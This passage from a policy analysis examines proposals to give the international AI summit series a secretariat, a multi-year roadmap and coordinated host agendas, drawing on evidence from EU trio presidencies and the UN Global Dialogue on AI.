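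The roadmap could help with that. A committee of the core governments would set out the main topics, priorities and intended results for several years ahead, and update them regularly with expert advice. Velasco separately suggested goals for three to five years, most of which would not change substantially. A roadmap written after Seoul would have listed the threshold proposals as due in Paris. To remove them, France would have had to persuade a committee that included Britain and South Korea, rather than leave them out of a draft.

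The committee would control only the track on advanced AI, where leading companies could sit as observers. Velasco and colleagues also want governments to focus their political declarations on advanced AI. But hosts would keep final authority over what their summits produce, which is a major weakness. Even if the committee scheduled a session on risk thresholds, an unwilling host could prevent it from producing a text.

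Someone also has to ask governments between summits what they have done to keep their promises. Velasco and colleagues propose keeping a small core team from summit to summit, perhaps as a permanent unit working alongside the host's appointees. The team could continue to follow up on promises after both co-hosts had moved on to other business. It could grow if the summit series did, and the host would keep its say over invitations and themes. A fully independent secretariat would provide stronger continuity, but it would cost more, require complex negotiations to set up and leave hosts less freedom.

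Ministers and technical experts would also meet between the annual summits to check progress and discuss the latest science, much as Britain and South Korea had originally planned for Seoul. After the Paris summit, Henry de Zoete, one of the principal authors, said in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter* that "we can't wait 12 months" and called for a summit every six months, because companies were now releasing new models quarterly.

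### What became of the recommendations

Velasco and colleagues proposed a timetable under which governments would have made the main changes within a year, before the New Delhi summit.

| Recommendation | Planned for | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Designate the next three hosts | Mid-2025 | Hosts known through 2028, but no formal procedure for choosing them |
| Begin setting up a secretariat | Mid-2025 | A new team for each summit |
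| Agree on who takes part, with two tracks | Early 2026 | Not adopted |
| Have three successive hosts plan together | Early 2026 | Informal help between hosts, but no joint agenda |
| Create standard handover procedures | Early 2026 | No public sign of any |
| Engage regularly with the United Nations | Early 2026 | Support for the UN dialogue on AI in the Paris statement, but not in the New Delhi Declaration |
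| Hold annual summits with interim meetings | No date given | Gaps of 12 and 16 months, with working groups in between |

In their July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues welcome the growing participation and the announcement of hosts through 2028. But they find that the series still relies on informal structures, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat, which limits its long-term effect on policy. They again call for a more durable secretariat, two tracks, coordinated agendas and technical meetings. ITU had been more optimistic in 2025, when it said the summits had moved from ad hoc gatherings to a more structured process. The summits had become regular, but hosts still set the agendas. A month after the July update, the Swiss Federal Council chose the theme and priorities for Geneva itself, as the French and Indian governments had done for their summits.

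Hosts have taken up the part of the plan that requires them to give up the least. An early announcement gives the next host more time and takes nothing away from the current one, while a roadmap or a separate track would require a host to give up part of its programme. The series has no members who could vote to adopt the whole plan, so a host would have to limit its own freedom first and then persuade its successor to accept the same limits.

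### Evidence from European Union presidencies

The best evidence on shared agendas comes from the European Union. Each Council presidency lasts six months, and since 2007 each group of three presidencies has had to agree on a joint programme. The Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU's *Trio programme* lists the current group as Ireland, Lithuania and Greece. The Council of the EU's *Eighteen-month programme of the Council (1 July 2026-31 December 2027)* (2026) shows that the General Secretariat, the Council's permanent office, sent the group's draft to the other governments three weeks before the Irish term began.

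Joint programmes seem to have sped up the Council's work. *The Trio Presidency and the Efficiency of Council Decision-Making* (van Gruisen, 2019) measured the time from the European Commission's proposal to the Council's first agreement for 1,927 legislative proposals from 2000 to 2012. At any given moment, a proposal introduced under a joint programme was 51% more likely to reach agreement than one introduced before 2007. The figure fell to 38% with further controls, such as the size and experience of the presiding country.

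Disagreement between governments also caused less delay. Before 2007, proposals took longer when the governments whose votes decided the outcome were further apart on the left–right scale. Under joint programmes, this effect almost disappeared. Van Gruisen suggests this is because each group of three is deliberately made up of different kinds of country, so its members have already made some of the compromises that the whole Council would otherwise have to negotiate.

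The timing makes this more convincing, because Germany started the system almost three years before the Lisbon Treaty took effect, so few other rules changed at the same time. But every country came under the new system at once, which leaves no comparison group, and a separate analysis of monthly averages gave a weaker result, significant only at the 10% level. The study also deals with legislation that the Commission, a permanent body, had already proposed. No permanent body does this for AI summits, and a new host can let an old promise lapse by not mentioning it.

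Studies that look at continuity more directly reach different conclusions. Raik (2015), in *The 'Trio Presidency' of the Council of the European Union*, traced how governments prepared the joint programmes from 2007 to 2012 and found that continuity had improved, which Raik credits to the existence of a formal programme, the presidencies' willingness to cooperate and the guidance of the Council Secretariat. *The Elusive Goal of Continuity?* (2013) concludes that the new rules did not put continuity first, because the chair of most legislative work still changed every six months.

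Most of the officials from three trios interviewed for Grumbinaite's *Not Much Beyond the Common Programme?* saw few benefits, and many regarded the joint programme as a formality. Jensen and Nedergaard (2014) compared four trios and found considerable variation between them. Both findings are compatible with faster legislation on average, since officials who find the programme tedious may still settle disputes while writing it.

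According to the interviews, officials often cooperated with the presidency just before or after their own, even if it belonged to another trio. A G20-style troika works the same way. This cooperation is relevant to the AI summits because it suggests that governments value help with the next handover more than a plan shared by a fixed group.

The European experience also makes a troika without a permanent office look less promising. If Raik is right, the Secretariat was one reason the joint programmes worked, and the AI summits have nothing similar. The three governments would have to write and update the plan themselves. Eighteen months would have covered three summits at the original pace of one every six months, but it is now barely longer than the gap between New Delhi and Geneva. A roadmap for three summits would have to last more than two years, and at least one of the governments would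 probably face an election in that time.

### Why hosts want a free hand

Velasco and colleagues raise the main objection to their own plan, which is that too many rules could put off both hosts and participants. They think the series depends more on political will than on any particular design, and that the freedom to shape a summit has helped create that will. A president who can build the event around national priorities will give it time and prestige, which negotiators can use to obtain commitments from others. But Velasco and colleagues add that the early enthusiasm may also be due to the determination of leaders in countries such as Britain and France, and not only to the freedom hosts had.

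Hosts have used the summits to promote investment at home, for example, which fits the objection. If governments had kept their declarations to advanced AI, France and India would have had no leaders' declaration on the subjects they cared about most. They might have put less effort into their summits or not offered to hold them. A European government accepts a joint programme partly because its turn to preside comes round anyway, whereas the AI summits depend on governments volunteering to host.

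Some countries still volunteer to host a summit when its subject is fixed. Spain and Kenya both offered to host a summit on military AI, though Kenya made its offer late. The AI summit series also had more than one candidate to host in 2027. When there are several candidates, whoever chooses the host can set conditions, such as reserving an afternoon for reports on earlier promises.

Few governments would turn down a summit because they lost control of one afternoon, but more might if they lost control of half the programme. The two-track plan is therefore much more exposed to this objection than the small core team. A team that keeps records and reminds people of deadlines would take little control from the host, though it would make it harder for the host to quietly let something drop.

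### Money and a home

The cost of a secretariat is probably a smaller obstacle than getting governments to pay for it when another country is hosting the summit and getting the publicity. A small secretariat is enough for the International AI Safety Report, and the salaries of a handful of officials would add little to what summit hosts already spend.

It would be harder to find a host for the secretariat that both China and the United States accept. If a single government hosted it, others could suspect that government of steering the agenda. The OECD already provides the secretariat of the Global Partnership on AI, but China is not an OECD member, and Velasco and colleagues warn that the choice of organisation could damage trust. The partnership's members still want to expand "on the basis of shared values" (GPAI, 2026), which is unlikely to reassure China.

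Both powers belong to the United Nations, but the United States has resisted giving it a role in the summits. The US government didn't want the Paris statement to mention the UN, according to a report in The Times cited by RUSI.

China is promoting its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In June 2026 it had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, but *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) found that it was still unclear who would fund it and who would make its decisions. Of the institutions and laws compared in that paper, it had made the least progress in setting up its working structures. Even with a major power sponsoring it, these questions were unresolved, so a summit series without members is unlikely to settle them quickly.

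Geneva might be easier for China and the United States to accept, although Switzerland has an interest in attracting such offices. A small team might not need a treaty or a new organisation. Past and future hosts could each lend it an official for a few years, which would also spread the cost. The team would be less independent than a formal secretariat, but the two governments would not have to agree on a parent organisation first.

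### The UN dialogue and ideas for Geneva

Governments could instead leave the follow-up to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The UN's new scientific panel presented its findings there, according to IISD (2026). Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) says the next meeting will be in New York in May 2027. The dialogue has a permanent organisation behind it and is open to every UN member. Leaving the follow-up to it would also mean fewer meetings for small ministries to attend. Before the dialogue opened, DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) asked whether the New Delhi promises would shape its work or become "largely ceremonial footnotes".

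However, the dialogue is poorly suited to checking most summit promises. Most UN members never adopted the Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds, so they have little reason to ask what became of it. The best-known commitments come from companies, which have played a larger part in the summits than in most meetings between governments. Velasco and colleagues therefore propose that the summits and the UN coordinate their dates and share information but remain separate.

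A Chatham House comment described the New Delhi summit as too crowded, with too many agendas, to produce a meaningful agreement on governance. It recommended working out solutions in smaller settings before taking them to a major gathering. This supports a separate track for advanced AI, or at least the proposed interim meetings.

Standing working groups could also keep the work small and continuous. Since Paris, each host has set up or planned its own groups. If groups carried over from one summit to the next, as Velasco suggests, their members would keep their records and unfinished tasks. The Paris governance group, for example, could have kept working on its unpublished review. A new host would inherit some themes it had not chosen, but Velasco would allow groups to merge or close over time.

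Several respondents to the Swiss consultation wanted a standing platform, according to GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026). The organisers made the more modest recommendation that, before the event, Switzerland should set up at least a mechanism to carry out and track the summit's results. The recommendation leaves open who would run or pay for this mechanism. The contributors were mostly Swiss and were not a representative sample.

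The timing is the most useful part of the recommendation. Before a summit, the host still has a budget, a project team and the attention of its ministers, and negotiators can still give each promise a deadline and a responsible official. Switzerland could start a public list of such promises without waiting for other governments to agree on a secretariat. It could also ask the United Arab Emirates to help draw up the list and report on it at their own summit in 2028. This would give the planned co-chair practical work.
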